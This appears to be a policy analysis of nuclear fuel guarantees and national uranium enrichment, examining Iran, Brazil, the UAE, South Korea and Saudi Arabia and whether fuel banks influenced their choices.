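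In early November, mediators gave Iran "concrete proposals" on its nuclear program, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*, which cites The New York Times. Iran sent the United States its own proposal through Qatar, but would discuss it only after the Americans met seven demands, including an end to sanctions, the release of frozen assets and war reparations, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Neither side has published its terms. On 5 December, with the strait still closed, Araghchi told a conference in Doha that the June memorandum could still serve as a basis for talks if the Americans were serious, as Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported.

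The most pressing nuclear issue by then was the uranium Iran had already enriched. Iran has about 440 kg at close to weapons grade, enough for as many as 11 weapons if enriched further, and most of it is probably underground at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Chapple's *Project Sapphire* reports that Kazakhstan, which already hosts the IAEA's fuel bank, has offered to take the uranium. The United States flew a large quantity of weapons-grade uranium out of Kazakhstan in the 1990s.

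Sending the uranium to a neutral custodian would address Iran's objection to handing it to the United States, but not its objection to giving it up at all. Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father as supreme leader, reportedly believes that sending the uranium abroad would leave Iran more exposed to attack. In November, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that the head of the national security council had repeated the refusal. If Iran is keeping the uranium to protect itself from attack, the uranium is no longer mainly a fuel reserve, even if it once was.

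### Did refusing free fuel prove weapons intent?

In Iran International's *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on ‘inalienable right’*, Witkoff says Iran's refusal of American fuel showed at once that it wanted enrichment only for weapons. Davenport answers that the refusal should have surprised nobody. Iran has long treated enrichment as a matter of sovereignty and a right under Article IV of the NPT. The president offering the fuel had walked out of one agreement and bombed Iran during talks on another. American negotiators also had no evident means of delivering the fuel, since supplying it would require a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block.

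The offer was a poor test of whether Iran wanted a bomb, and Witkoff learned much less from the answer than he believed. A government that wanted a bomb would have refused, but so would one that wanted only reactor fuel and expected the Americans to stop supplying it, as they had with India. Iran also could not fall back on the IAEA's fuel bank, because it did not meet the criteria.

Other evidence supports his suspicion considerably better than the refusal does. BASIC's *The IAEA and Iran*, a 2004 briefing from a British-American think tank, describes undeclared work on enrichment, conversion and plutonium separation over as long as 18 years, on a scale nobody had suspected. Iran gave the IAEA a supposedly complete history in October 2003. The agency then found that Iran had left out drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, which it had received in 1994, and experiments based on them. Iran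 also built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow and told the IAEA about it only in September 2009. It ran an organised weapons program until 2003, as Davenport accepts.

Iran's enrichment is also hard to justify economically. In June 2025 Iran held about 6 tonnes of uranium enriched to no more than 5%, less than a third of one yearly reload for a reactor like Bushehr, which Russia supplies anyway. Even counting the uranium that Iran shipped out under the 2015 deal or enriched further, nearly twenty years of enrichment had probably produced little more than one reload. The American official who said that it "makes absolutely no sense" for Iran to enrich was right if the goal was cheap electricity.

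The IAEA figures for that month also include 184 kg enriched to 20% and 441 kg enriched to 60%. Witkoff put the 20% stock at 1,000 kg, more than five times the IAEA's figure. The agency sees no credible civilian use for uranium enriched to 60%, and Iran is the only country without nuclear weapons that has produced it.

Witkoff's reading doesn't explain why Iran stopped short of building a weapon for so long. It had the knowledge and, by 2025, enough material for several weapons within weeks. Yet US intelligence agencies judged that year that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not restarted the program he suspended in 2003. The IAEA found no credible evidence of weapons-related work after 2009. Iran also kept to the limits in the 2015 deal while the United States honored it, and in February it offered to pause enrichment and dilute the uranium that made it dangerous. Iran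 could have been stalling all along, but that seems less likely over twenty-three years.

Davenport's explanation doesn't fit the dates, because the secret work began in the 1980s, decades before Trump abandoned any agreement. Iran could argue, with some justification, that it had to hide its purchases because the United States was pressing suppliers not to sell, but that doesn't explain the weapons research. Sovereignty and pride are good reasons for having an enrichment plant but weak reasons for stockpiling uranium enriched to 60%. Iran could plausibly have built up that stockpile as a bargaining chip after 2018, but it would still be a threat. A government mainly worried about a cutoff could have bought and stored several years of finished fuel, as Iran did for the Tehran reactor, for a tiny fraction of what the enrichment program has cost Iran in sanctions and bombing.

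Davenport was asking whether the Americans had good grounds for giving up on the talks, not trying to explain forty years of Iranian policy. On that narrower question, her argument is stronger.

Hedging, or keeping the option of a weapon without deciding to build one, fits more of the evidence than either account. It would explain why Iran concealed its work and then stopped the weapons program when inspectors closed in, and why it offered to pause enrichment but never to give it up. Wounded pride and real distrust of suppliers probably also played a part. The weakness of hedging as an explanation is that almost any behaviour short of a nuclear test would fit it.

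A better experiment would have removed each of Iran's excuses by offering several years of finished fuel, delivered in advance from more than one country, and a jointly run plant on Iranian soil. If Iran had refused that, Witkoff's conclusion would have been hard to dispute. The 2025 consortium proposal came closest to this, but the two governments were still arguing about where to put the plant when the bombing started.

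Iran's aims may also have changed since it turned down the fuel. The New York Times reported in November that a growing number of Iranian clerics and officials were pressing their leaders to drop the pledge against nuclear weapons. If they succeed, the decision will reflect what Iran wants after two wars, so it will be poor evidence of its earlier aims.

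## Why did Brazil build its own enrichment plant?

Brazil has been a democracy since 1985, and its 1988 constitution allows nuclear activities only for peaceful purposes. It joined the NPT in 1998 and, unlike Iran, would probably meet the criteria for the IAEA's fuel bank. It has only two power reactors and can buy enriched uranium abroad for both. Yet the state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) runs a centrifuge plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and wants to make it several times larger. A desire for nuclear weapons explains little of this today, although it may have been a motive in the 1980s.

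### An American guarantee, withdrawn

Brazil wanted to enrich uranium long before anyone threatened its fuel supply. It tried to buy three centrifuges from West Germany in 1953 and 1954, but the United States blocked the attempt, according to *An Evolving Identity* (Kassenova, 2014), a study based largely on interviews with Brazilian officials and specialists. In 1967 Brazil's military government formally decided to develop the whole fuel cycle.

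Brazil's first power reactor, Angra 1, came from the American company Westinghouse under a 1971 agreement. The United States guaranteed its fuel supply. Brazil later asked Westinghouse for enrichment technology. The company refused, in line with American policy, but offered more reactors if Brazil kept using American fuel.

The United States withdrew its fuel guarantee for Angra 1 in 1974, three years after giving it, when it ran short of enrichment capacity. The withdrawal ended Brazil's talks with Westinghouse on a $10 billion contract for up to twelve reactors. Angra 1 did not begin commercial operation until 1985, so Brazil lost no electricity at the time. But Carlos Feu Alvim, later a senior official in nuclear inspections, told Kassenova that "we became aware of the importance of autonomy".

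The 1967 decision shows that Brazil's ambition predated 1974, although Brazilians often start the story that year, which makes the plant look like a reaction to an unreliable supplier. The withdrawal of the guarantee made the ambition much easier to defend and led Brazil to look for another partner.

### The German agreement and an offer of fuel

In 1975 West Germany agreed to build up to eight reactors in Brazil and to transfer the technology for every step of the fuel cycle. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed West Germany to cancel the sensitive parts. West Germany kept to the agreement but would transfer only one enrichment method, the jet nozzle, which separates isotopes by forcing gas at high speed around a curved wall. Brazil had to accept inspection of the facilities.

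President Jimmy Carter's administration then suggested that Brazil postpone enrichment and reprocessing indefinitely in return for a guaranteed fuel supply. Brazil's foreign minister, Antonio Azeredo da Silveira, advised President Ernesto Geisel against this in a letter that Kassenova quotes. Silveira objected that the offer covered only the reactors already agreed with West Germany, and that nobody could foresee what conditions suppliers might add later. He also wrote that Brazil would end up in "a permanent situation of dependence" after making huge investments.

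A better contract might have dealt with the first two objections. The worry about new conditions was reasonable, since the American act of 1978 added one that Brazil did not meet. The complaint about dependence is different, because it would apply even to a supplier that never missed a delivery.

The German agreement delivered much less than promised. The jet nozzle was experimental and, in Alvim's view, would have been uneconomical even if it had worked. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil shut down its pilot plant at Resende before it had enriched any uranium. Of the German-designed reactors, only Angra 2 has started up, and not until 2000. Angra 3 is still unfinished.

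### The navy's centrifuges

The armed forces lost patience with the jet nozzle and disliked the inspections that came with it. In 1979 the military government started a secret program outside international safeguards. The air force worked on enriching uranium with lasers, and the army worked on a reactor that would have been well suited to making plutonium. The navy chose centrifuges because it wanted fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine.

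The navy was by far the most successful. Its engineers had a centrifuge working in 1981 and nine by 1984, and the government announced their success in 1987. A pilot plant followed at Aramar, the navy's research centre in the state of São Paulo. Officials have always called the technology wholly Brazilian, but *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, by Morrison, cites a researcher who found that officials delayed the 1987 announcement so they could secretly import equipment, including a special West German lathe for making centrifuges.

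Whether Brazil was also trying to build a bomb is still disputed. José Sarney, the first civilian president after military rule, said in 2005 that the military had tried to build one. A parliamentary inquiry in 1990 reportedly found designs for two weapons, and the air force had dug a deep shaft in the Amazon that looked like a test site. The historian Matias Spektor told Kassenova that the military offered the country's leaders a weapons option at least three times and never got approval. Other archival work traces those offers to groups in the air force, not the navy. The evidence is consistent with the government letting some officers prepare for a weapon but never deciding to build one.

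President Fernando Collor de Mello ended this in September 1990 by shovelling earth into the test shaft in front of the press. The following year Brazil and Argentina, long-standing rivals, set up a joint agency, ABACC, to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and both accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The air force and army projects closed, but the navy kept its centrifuges. Michael Barletta, who studied the program, saw this as a tacit exchange in which the armed forces gave up the option of a bomb and kept their role in nuclear technology.

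A few politicians have since reopened the question. In 2009 the vice-president, José Alencar, told a newspaper that nuclear weapons would deter attack and earn Brazil more respect. His government did not adopt the idea, but such remarks still make some people in Argentina uneasy.

### What the inspectors could see

In 2000 INB hired the navy to build a commercial plant at Resende with navy-designed centrifuges. IAEA inspectors who visited the unfinished plant in February and March 2004 found that panels hid the centrifuges.

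Brazil said it was protecting a trade secret. Its centrifuges spin on electromagnetic bearings, which officials said made them 25% more efficient than existing models. It also argued that inspectors did not need to see the machines to tell whether anyone was diverting uranium. Sceptics suspected Brazil of hiding the design's source, perhaps Urenco or Pakistan. Squassoni and Fite mention critics who said that Urenco had tried similar bearings and dropped them as inefficient. An article in *Science* estimated that the plant could make enough material for five or six warheads a year, which Brazil angrily denied.

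Brazil had covered centrifuges before without trouble, but only in a small pilot plant. At an industrial plant, inspectors could miss a diversion large enough to matter. The IAEA was also struggling to get answers from Iran at the time, and Iran might demand any concession that Brazil received.

The two sides settled in November, after inspectors visited again. The terms are confidential. According to Morrison, Brazil reportedly reduced the size of the panels and let inspectors see pipes and valves, while the IAEA dropped its request for unrestricted access and got closer monitoring of the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the machines. Squassoni and Fite add that Brazil could keep hiding the bearings in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later parts.

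This was a sensible compromise, because records of the uranium entering and leaving the plant are better evidence of diversion than a view of the centrifuges' bearings. But the IAEA does not measure how much uranium each centrifuge can enrich, so an operator could in theory understate the plant's capacity and use the excess to enrich undeclared uranium. INB officially opened the plant in May 2006.

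### Why Brazil refuses the Additional Protocol

Brazil has still not signed the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access to its sites. Its officials most often argue that countries without nuclear weapons should not take on further obligations while the countries that have them do so little to disarm. Squassoni and Fite write that Brazil joined the NPT assuming it could keep and expand its nuclear industry and would face no inspections beyond those it had already accepted.

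Brazil also has practical objections to wider inspections, which might expose the centrifuge design and would extend to a navy program that Brazil would rather keep private. One diplomat said in 2004 that an open, democratic country with a good record did not need such inspections. Brazil also argues that ABACC's checks are enough, and Argentine scientists and ABACC's own inspectors mostly agree. Argentina's government is less sure, and scholars there told Kassenova that it would like Brazil to sign so that Argentina could sign too.

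Negotiators could probably find a way to protect the centrifuge design, as they did in 2004. The disarmament argument is much harder to answer because it depends on what other governments do. Brazil's refusal to accept the protocol would also have disqualified it from guaranteed fuel under the six supplier countries' 2006 plan, as would its enrichment of uranium.

### "Designed not to work"

On 11 September 2009, two American diplomats asked Fabio Simao Alves of Brazil's foreign ministry what the ministry thought of the Russian reserve and the IAEA fuel bank. Alves was acting head of the division that handled disarmament and sensitive technologies. According to the diplomats' report, US Embassy Brasilia's *Brazil* (2009), he called the proposals good ideas that needed more work. Brazil's one fixed condition was that they must not interfere with a country's right to enrich and reprocess. Brazil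 wanted that point settled first, though Alves did not say the proposals would interfere.

Most of Alves's questions were about who could use the banks. He asked what a country could do that would make every supplier refuse it without leading the UN to act against it. Iran and North Korea had lost their suppliers, but the banks would have turned both away. He could not think of a country that would need the fuel and also qualify for it, and he said the banks looked "designed not to work".

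This is the best short criticism of the fuel banks by any government official. It is slightly overstated, because a quarrel with one powerful government could scare off other sellers.

The embassy thought Brazil might let the proposals through if the United States answered Brazil's questions. Eleven weeks later Brazil voted against the Russian reserve, and in 2010 it abstained on the IAEA bank.

### How much uranium does Resende enrich?

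INB says Resende can meet 70% of Angra 1's needs, and World Nuclear News' *INB and Amazul sign contract for next Resende phase* repeats that figure. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Push for Uranium Enrichment* gives about 40%. INB's management report for 2023 suggests both could be roughly right.

The plant has ten cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, with a nominal capacity of 70,000 SWU a year. INB (2024) explains that only 52,000 SWU was available, because some of the centrifuges had been running continuously for more than ten years and some supporting equipment dated from the jet-nozzle project of the 1980s. The plant produced 8,075 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride in 2023, up from 3,142 kg the year before.

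Angra 1 is a fairly small reactor of 640 megawatts. Scaling down the usual figures for a large reactor suggests that it needs between 64,000 and 77,000 SWU a year, or about 19 tonnes of enriched uranium hexafluoride. The available 52,000 SWU would cover roughly 70% to 80% of that, but the 8 tonnes produced in 2023, a good year, would cover only about 42%. The 52,000 SWU is therefore probably the plant's capacity rather than its actual output. By the same estimate, the plant's 2022 output covered about a sixth of Angra 1's needs. These percentages leave out Angra 2, which is twice as large.

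INB's percentages also deserve some caution because they have changed so much. In a 2011 presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Brazil's congress, the company expected the plant's first phase to supply all of Angra 1 and a fifth of Angra 2 by 2016. In 2014, when Resende was about to supply Angra 1 for the first time, INB claimed enough capacity for 80% of the reactor's needs (World Nuclear News, *Brazil's Angra plant to get domestic fuel*, 2014). It later claimed that seven cascades could meet about 50%. INB completed the first phase in November 2022, six years late, and the plant still could not fully supply Angra 1.

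The second phase would add more than 30 cascades. INB expects it to cover Angra 1 and 2 by 2033 and Angra 3 by 2037, but The Rio Times reports that the company does not have the money.

More centrifuges alone would not make Brazil independent. The country has no commercial plant to convert uranium into uranium hexafluoride, the form that centrifuges enrich. In 2023 INB had such trouble buying hexafluoride abroad that it fed the centrifuges depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment. ENBPar, INB's state-owned parent company, lists a first conversion plant among its plans in its *Relatório da Administração 2025* (2026). INB also imports some parts for its fuel assemblies, and it worries about the price of those for Angra 2 because Germany has closed the reactors that used the same type.

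### Still a customer of Russia

Most of Brazil's enrichment still happens abroad. INB used to send its uranium to Canada for conversion and then to Urenco in Europe. In March 2025, INB signed a contract with a company in the Rosatom group to process up to 275 tonnes of Brazilian uranium concentrate. Rosatom won the work, worth about $40 million, against competitors including a Chinese state company, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The enriched uranium is due back by December 2027. Petronotícias' *Rússia assina acordo para aumentar processamento de urânio do Brasil em 25%* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed in June 2026 to increase the amount by 25%.

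In another Russian deal, Rosatom's mining arm, Uranium One, agreed in 2026 to set up a joint venture called Nadina Minerals with Núcleo Brasil Energia Participações (NBEPar), a private Brazilian company. INB's parent, the similarly named ENBPar, is not a partner. The venture will explore for and extract critical minerals, according to World Nuclear News' *Brazil's NBEPar and Rosatom create joint venture* (2026). Rosatom hopes it will lead to more work in the fuel cycle, but the deal doesn't involve enrichment and gives Russia no share in Resende.

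Brazil was contracting for more Russian enrichment while American and European utilities were trying to do without it. A government very worried about a cutoff would probably have spread its orders among more suppliers.

### Which motives could a fuel bank have satisfied?

Brazil is better placed than most countries to use a fuel bank. It makes its own fuel assemblies at Resende, so it would not need a foreign company to turn the bank's low-enriched uranium into fuel. Based on the IAEA's figures, the bank in Kazakhstan holds enough to run the Angra 1 and 2 reactors for about 18 months.

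But neither bank would have helped in the 1974 episode that Brazilians cite as proof that they need their own plant. The Angarsk reserve does not cover commercial problems such as a shortage of capacity, and Brazil would have failed the IAEA's criteria as well, because it refused full inspections at the time.

Goldemberg argued in 2007 that an IAEA bank would still be useful to Brazil. He thought it would add to the country's security and remove the need for a much larger plant, so Resende could stay small as a "safety net" while Brazil kept importing most of its fuel. Brazil has done almost exactly that, but the bank had little to do with it. Lack of money has kept the plant small, and INB, which finished the first phase three years after the bank opened, wants to quadruple the number of cascades.

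The economic case for the Resende plant is weak. Goldemberg estimates that domestic enrichment becomes economical at about 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, and Brazil has about 2,000. Morrison estimates that the plant cost $180 million and saves $10 million to $12 million a year on fuel, so recovering the investment would take at least 15 years, even without counting operating costs.

Exports could improve those figures, but so far they have been tiny. INB's first foreign sale of enriched uranium was four tonnes of powder to Argentina for $4.5 million, according to DefesaNet, a Brazilian defence news site. At most, a fuel bank could buy some of its stock from INB.

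Fuel banks are even less able to supply the submarine. Brazil is expected to use uranium enriched to 18% or 19%, while the banks stock less than 5%, and customers of the IAEA bank must promise never to use its LEU for military purposes. The navy therefore needs its own enrichment for as long as it wants the submarine. It once hoped to have one in service by 2025, but in August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was still urging its completion in a re-election campaign speech at Aramar. RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* (2026) reports that he linked the submarine to enriching uranium for peaceful purposes and selling it to the world, and said that speeches alone do not give a country sovereignty.

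Lula's speech mixes different motives, and pride probably connects them. INB's president called the centrifuges a source of pride for all Brazilians. Kassenova concludes that the submarine, too, is above all about Brazil's standing in the world. Pride also explains better than supply security why Brazil would pay for decades to make a small part of its fuel at home while buying the rest from Russia.

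In 2005 Squassoni and Fite considered what it would take to persuade Brazil to give up Resende. They suggested help with naval reactors, contracts for INB, money for Angra 3, a leading role in a regional fuel centre and American support for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but not an emergency reserve of reactor fuel. They also thought the United States might have to cancel two enrichment plants of its own.

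## Which states gave up enrichment, and did guarantees persuade them?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised the United States in 2009 that it would not enrich uranium on its territory, a promise that neither Brazil nor Iran was ever willing to make. Few countries have made a binding promise of this kind. The United States signs a nuclear cooperation agreement, called a 123 agreement after a section of US law, with each country that wants American reactors or fuel. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 of these agreements. Only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet what diplomats call the "gold standard", which requires the partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing and accept the Additional Protocol.

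### The Emirates' bargain

In a March 2008 white paper, published before it had decided to build any reactors, the UAE renounced enrichment and reprocessing at home. It said it would instead seek long-term fuel contracts with "reliable and responsible governments and contractors". It gave up little that it could have used soon. The papers President Obama sent to Congress, printed in U.S. Congress' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), describe a country with virtually no nuclear science or technology of its own.

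The UAE's renunciation of enrichment was at first only a policy. The UAE and the United States signed a cooperation agreement in January 2009, then reopened the text, mainly to turn the policy into an explicit ban. Article 7 of the version they signed that May bars the UAE from having enrichment or reprocessing plants, or doing related work, on its territory. If the UAE breaks this promise, the United States can stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The agreement runs for 30 years, but the ban continues after that for as long as any nuclear material or equipment covered by the agreement remains in the country.

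Under another article, nothing in the agreement affects the parties' inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy. The UAE therefore kept the right and promised not to use it. This fits Argentina's 2005 position that a country gives up a technology only if it agrees to.

In return, the UAE could buy American reactors, components and LEU. It also received advance permission to send used fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, which was useful because it had just given up reprocessing its own. When the two governments decide how much LEU the UAE may hold, they must consider the supply constraints its renunciation creates, which seems to leave room for a generous stockpile.

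The promise of fuel is weaker than the ban. The United States promises only to "endeavor" to maintain the fuel supply, through timely exports and other feasible steps. The article includes no reserve stock and no named replacement supplier. India, which had already lost a supplier, had asked for much more two years earlier.

The fuel banks cannot have persuaded the UAE to give up enrichment, because it announced its policy twenty months before the IAEA's Board approved the Angarsk reserve and signed the ban ten years before the bank in Kazakhstan opened. It still evidently liked the idea of a fuel bank, since it pledged $10 million towards the one in Kazakhstan. The UAE would hardly have renounced enrichment unless it expected to be able to buy fuel reliably, and the white paper presents the two as parts of one deal. But the UAE expected reliable supply to come from ordinary contracts and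 good relations with the supplier governments.

The UAE also got the United States to confirm that its terms would be no less favourable than those given to any other state without nuclear weapons in the Middle East. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement. The United States must consult but does not have to agree, so the UAE would have a strong argument for changing its terms but would not be automatically released from them.

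After the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium, the UAE's ambassador in Washington reportedly told Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that his country no longer felt bound by its agreement (The Times of Israel's *UAE to US lawmaker*). Iran's deal was not a 123 agreement, so the clause did not obviously apply, and the UAE has not built an enrichment plant. The UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* presents the renunciation as a voluntary commitment and the program as a global model.

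### South Korea asks to enrich

South Korea has about 26 power reactors and builds them abroad, including the four in the UAE. In a 1972 agreement with the United States, it agreed to forgo enrichment and reprocessing (Davenport 2025, *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*). When the two governments negotiated a replacement in 2015, South Korea sought advance consent for both activities but did not get it (Kim 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*). Instead, they set up a joint commission that could approve enrichment to no more than 20%.

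American policy changed in November 2025, when the White House said after a summit between the two presidents that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea (*Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting*, 2025). This falls short of permission, since the process must stay within the existing agreement and American law. Formal talks on carrying out the summit's security and economic agreements began in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By July, the enrichment and reprocessing part was moving much more slowly than expected, according to 유 (2026), in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*.

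South Korea says its reasons are commercial. It wants reprocessing to deal with used fuel and the ability to supply enriched uranium for the reactors it sells. In Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025), the national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, insisted that the purposes were purely economic. This is quite plausible for a reactor exporter, because its Russian competitor, Rosatom, tends to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel.

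Other governments have some reason to suspect South Korea of keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons. Davenport notes that Yoon Suk Yeol, president until 2025, suggested that the country might need them against North Korea, and that the US Energy Department put South Korea on a list of proliferation risks in December 2024. The current president, Lee Jae-myung, is not asking for weapons, but South Koreans are still debating them.

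Fuel guarantees hardly feature in this. The fact sheet mentions finding fuel for South Korea's planned nuclear submarines but makes no promise about fuel for its power stations. The closest thing to an offer came in October 2026, when an American official in Seoul said the United States had invested about $3 billion in enrichment to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). More American enrichment would make the market safer for South Korea as a buyer, but it wouldn't help a company that wants to sell fuel with its own reactors.

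### Saudi Arabia refuses the gold standard

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet, but it has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for two 1,400-megawatt reactors. In 2023 its energy minister said that the country would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle" and export some of the output. A joint study by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, cited by the Arms Control Association (2026), found that mining the country's known uranium deposits would be "severely uneconomic".

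The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible".

American and Saudi negotiators talked for more than a decade, and the talks repeatedly stalled because Saudi Arabia would not renounce enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands, and the two governments signed an agreement in July 2026. It sets out a sequence of steps towards enrichment:

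1. The two governments spend two years on a joint study of enrichment and conversion.
2. If they then agree in writing, they can work out arrangements for enriching uranium to 5%.
3. After a second study, they can raise the limit to 20%.

The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology, which it has never transferred to a state without nuclear weapons. News reports describe a possible "black-box" plant run by Americans. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study recommended against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue a plant by itself or with another supplier after ten years. That term may be in one of two confidential side letters.

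American officials have played down the prospect of enrichment under the deal. Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material". Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said there was no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term, because "they don't even have a nuclear reactor yet". Menton also doubts that the study could justify a plant on commercial or security grounds, and thinks it may only postpone the argument. They may be right about the next few years, but the deal still gives Saudi Arabia a written route to enrichment, which the UAE agreed to give up.

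The day after the signing was announced, Trump added that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. Two Democratic senators said on 1 December that they expected a vote within days on a resolution to block the agreement (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). Opponents would need enough votes in Congress to override a veto, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecasts that the agreement will take effect later in December.

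The main provision on fuel commits Saudi Arabia, the customer, to work with approved suppliers for its reactors and their fuel. The American side intends those suppliers to be mostly American. PBS's *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation* describes a 30-year arrangement exclusively for American companies. Saudi Arabia is in effect giving the United States a guaranteed market, and a possible enrichment plant is part of what it gets in return. This is close to the opposite of the UAE's bargain, in which the UAE renounced enrichment in exchange for supply.

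### Counting the enriching states

Fourteen countries are publicly known to have run enrichment plants of some size since 2005, when the United States offered the first of the new fuel reserves. The count leaves out Israel, which has never confirmed whether it enriches uranium.

| Countries | Position in 2005 | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, China, France, Britain | Enriching | Still have plants |
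| Germany, Netherlands, Japan, India, Pakistan | Enriching | Still have plants |
| Brazil | Navy pilot plant | Opened a commercial plant in 2006 |
| Iran | Work suspended during talks | Resumed in 2006; Israel and the United States bombed its plants in 2025 |
| North Korea | Suspected of secret work | Showed American visitors a centrifuge plant in 2010 |
| Argentina | Old plant idle | Revived it on a very small scale |

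Brazil, Iran, Argentina and North Korea expanded or resumed enrichment after 2005, all building on earlier work. The first three had begun by the 1980s, and North Korea had been buying centrifuge technology well before anyone proposed a fuel bank. No country is publicly known to have started an enrichment program after 2005 and built a working plant.

No country has closed a working enrichment plant in return for assured fuel. The clearest cases of countries voluntarily giving up enrichment came before the fuel banks existed. South Africa shut its enrichment plants in the 1990s, when it was also dismantling its nuclear weapons, and Libya agreed in 2003 to hand over its centrifuge equipment.

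The feared wave of new enrichers never came, but it probably wouldn't have come even without the fuel banks. Most countries have no power reactors, and Menton writes that most governments have found buying enriched uranium cheaper than making it and less likely to arouse suspicion. Iran and North Korea did build plants, but they could not have qualified for fuel from a bank while they were building them. A bank could have influenced only a government that was seriously considering a plant, could qualify for the fuel, and was worried mainly about a cutoff. There may have been so few of these governments in twenty years that a count of new plants is little evidence of whether the banks worked.

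Finding the effect of guarantees would require records of a particular government's decision, ideally one that had costed an enrichment plant and then dropped it. The UAE left such records, and it made the important decisions before the fuel banks were set up.

### When does a small plant pay?

Goldemberg put the break-even point for national enrichment at about 10,000 megawatts, or ten large reactors. Each reactor needs roughly 100,000 to 120,000 SWU a year, so a plant serving all ten would have to produce at least a million SWU a year, about fourteen times the nominal capacity of Brazil's plant at Resende.

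A small enrichment plant has higher unit costs because some costs hardly depend on output. It needs centrifuge designers, guards, spare parts and inspectors' equipment much as a large plant does, but has far less output to spread the cost over. It also has to compete with the big exporters, which paid for their technology long ago. When Goldemberg wrote in 2007, those exporters had more capacity than they could sell.

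A government worried only about a cutoff can buy extra fuel and store it, which is cheaper than building its own enrichment plant. When Russia stocked the Angarsk reserve, one yearly reload for a large reactor was worth about $50 million. At that price, a country with one large reactor could have stored three years of LEU for $150 million. Resende cost Brazil more than that and still cannot fully supply one fairly small reactor. Prices have changed since. Stored LEU still has to go to a fabricator, but so does LEU from a national plant.

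Comparing the break-even point with what countries have actually done gives a crude test of how far cost explains their choices.

| Country | Nuclear capacity | Policy on enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 26,000 megawatts | Buys abroad; seeks its own |
| UAE | About 5,600 megawatts | Renounced it |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,800 megawatts planned | Wants the option |
| Brazil | About 2,000 megawatts | Enriches and plans to expand |
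| Iran | About 1,000 megawatts | Built plants; refuses to give enrichment up |

The cost explanation fits the UAE and South Korea well. The UAE is well below the 10,000-megawatt line and gave up enrichment, while South Korea is far above it and wants an enrichment plant. It also fits most of the established enrichers. The United States, China, France, Russia and Japan all have more than 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands do not, but their joint company, Urenco, sells worldwide, so the size of their own reactor fleets hardly matters.

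This explanation fits Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Iran badly. All three want enrichment despite having small programs and no established export business. Goldemberg suggests that in such cases countries may keep a small plant as a "safety net" against political cutoffs, whatever the cost. This is the only motive that a fuel bank addresses directly. It may partly explain Brazil's interest in enrichment, but it makes little sense as the main motive for Saudi Arabia, which has no reactor to keep running.

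The threshold is a rough estimate from a short article published nearly twenty years ago. A country that expected enrichment prices to rise, or valued the skills, could reasonably build below it. But Saudi Arabia's planned reactors come to less than a third of the threshold, and small changes to the assumptions would not close that gap.

### Why most states hold back

Cheap supply on the market is the best general explanation for why countries don't enrich, because it covers the most countries and doesn't depend on a treaty. Vietnam and Jordan are fairly good examples. Vietnam's 123 agreement with the United States took effect in 2014 without the "gold standard", a binding renunciation of enrichment, and American talks with Jordan stalled over the same demand, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Neither country gave up enrichment on the American terms, but neither has built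 an enrichment plant, which would have been a strange investment without a power reactor to fuel.

American pressure explains much better than market supply why South Korea still buys its enrichment abroad, long after passing the break-even point. South Korea needed American consent to enrich American-supplied uranium, and when the United States refused its request, it went without enrichment. Its prospects improved only when the United States changed its mind. Taiwan, the other country with gold standard terms, ended a secret weapons program under American pressure in the 1980s.

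Limits on technology sales also put pressure on states. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members should export enrichment technology only to countries with the Additional Protocol or a comparable regional arrangement. The rule is not binding, but Menton notes that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in selling enrichment technology to its customers. According to Ruchkin, potential users of the fuel banks told the IAEA after its 2006 meeting on guarantees that export controls and inspections were the best multilateral ways to control sensitive technology. They also thought that fuel guarantees might cast doubt on the credibility of both.

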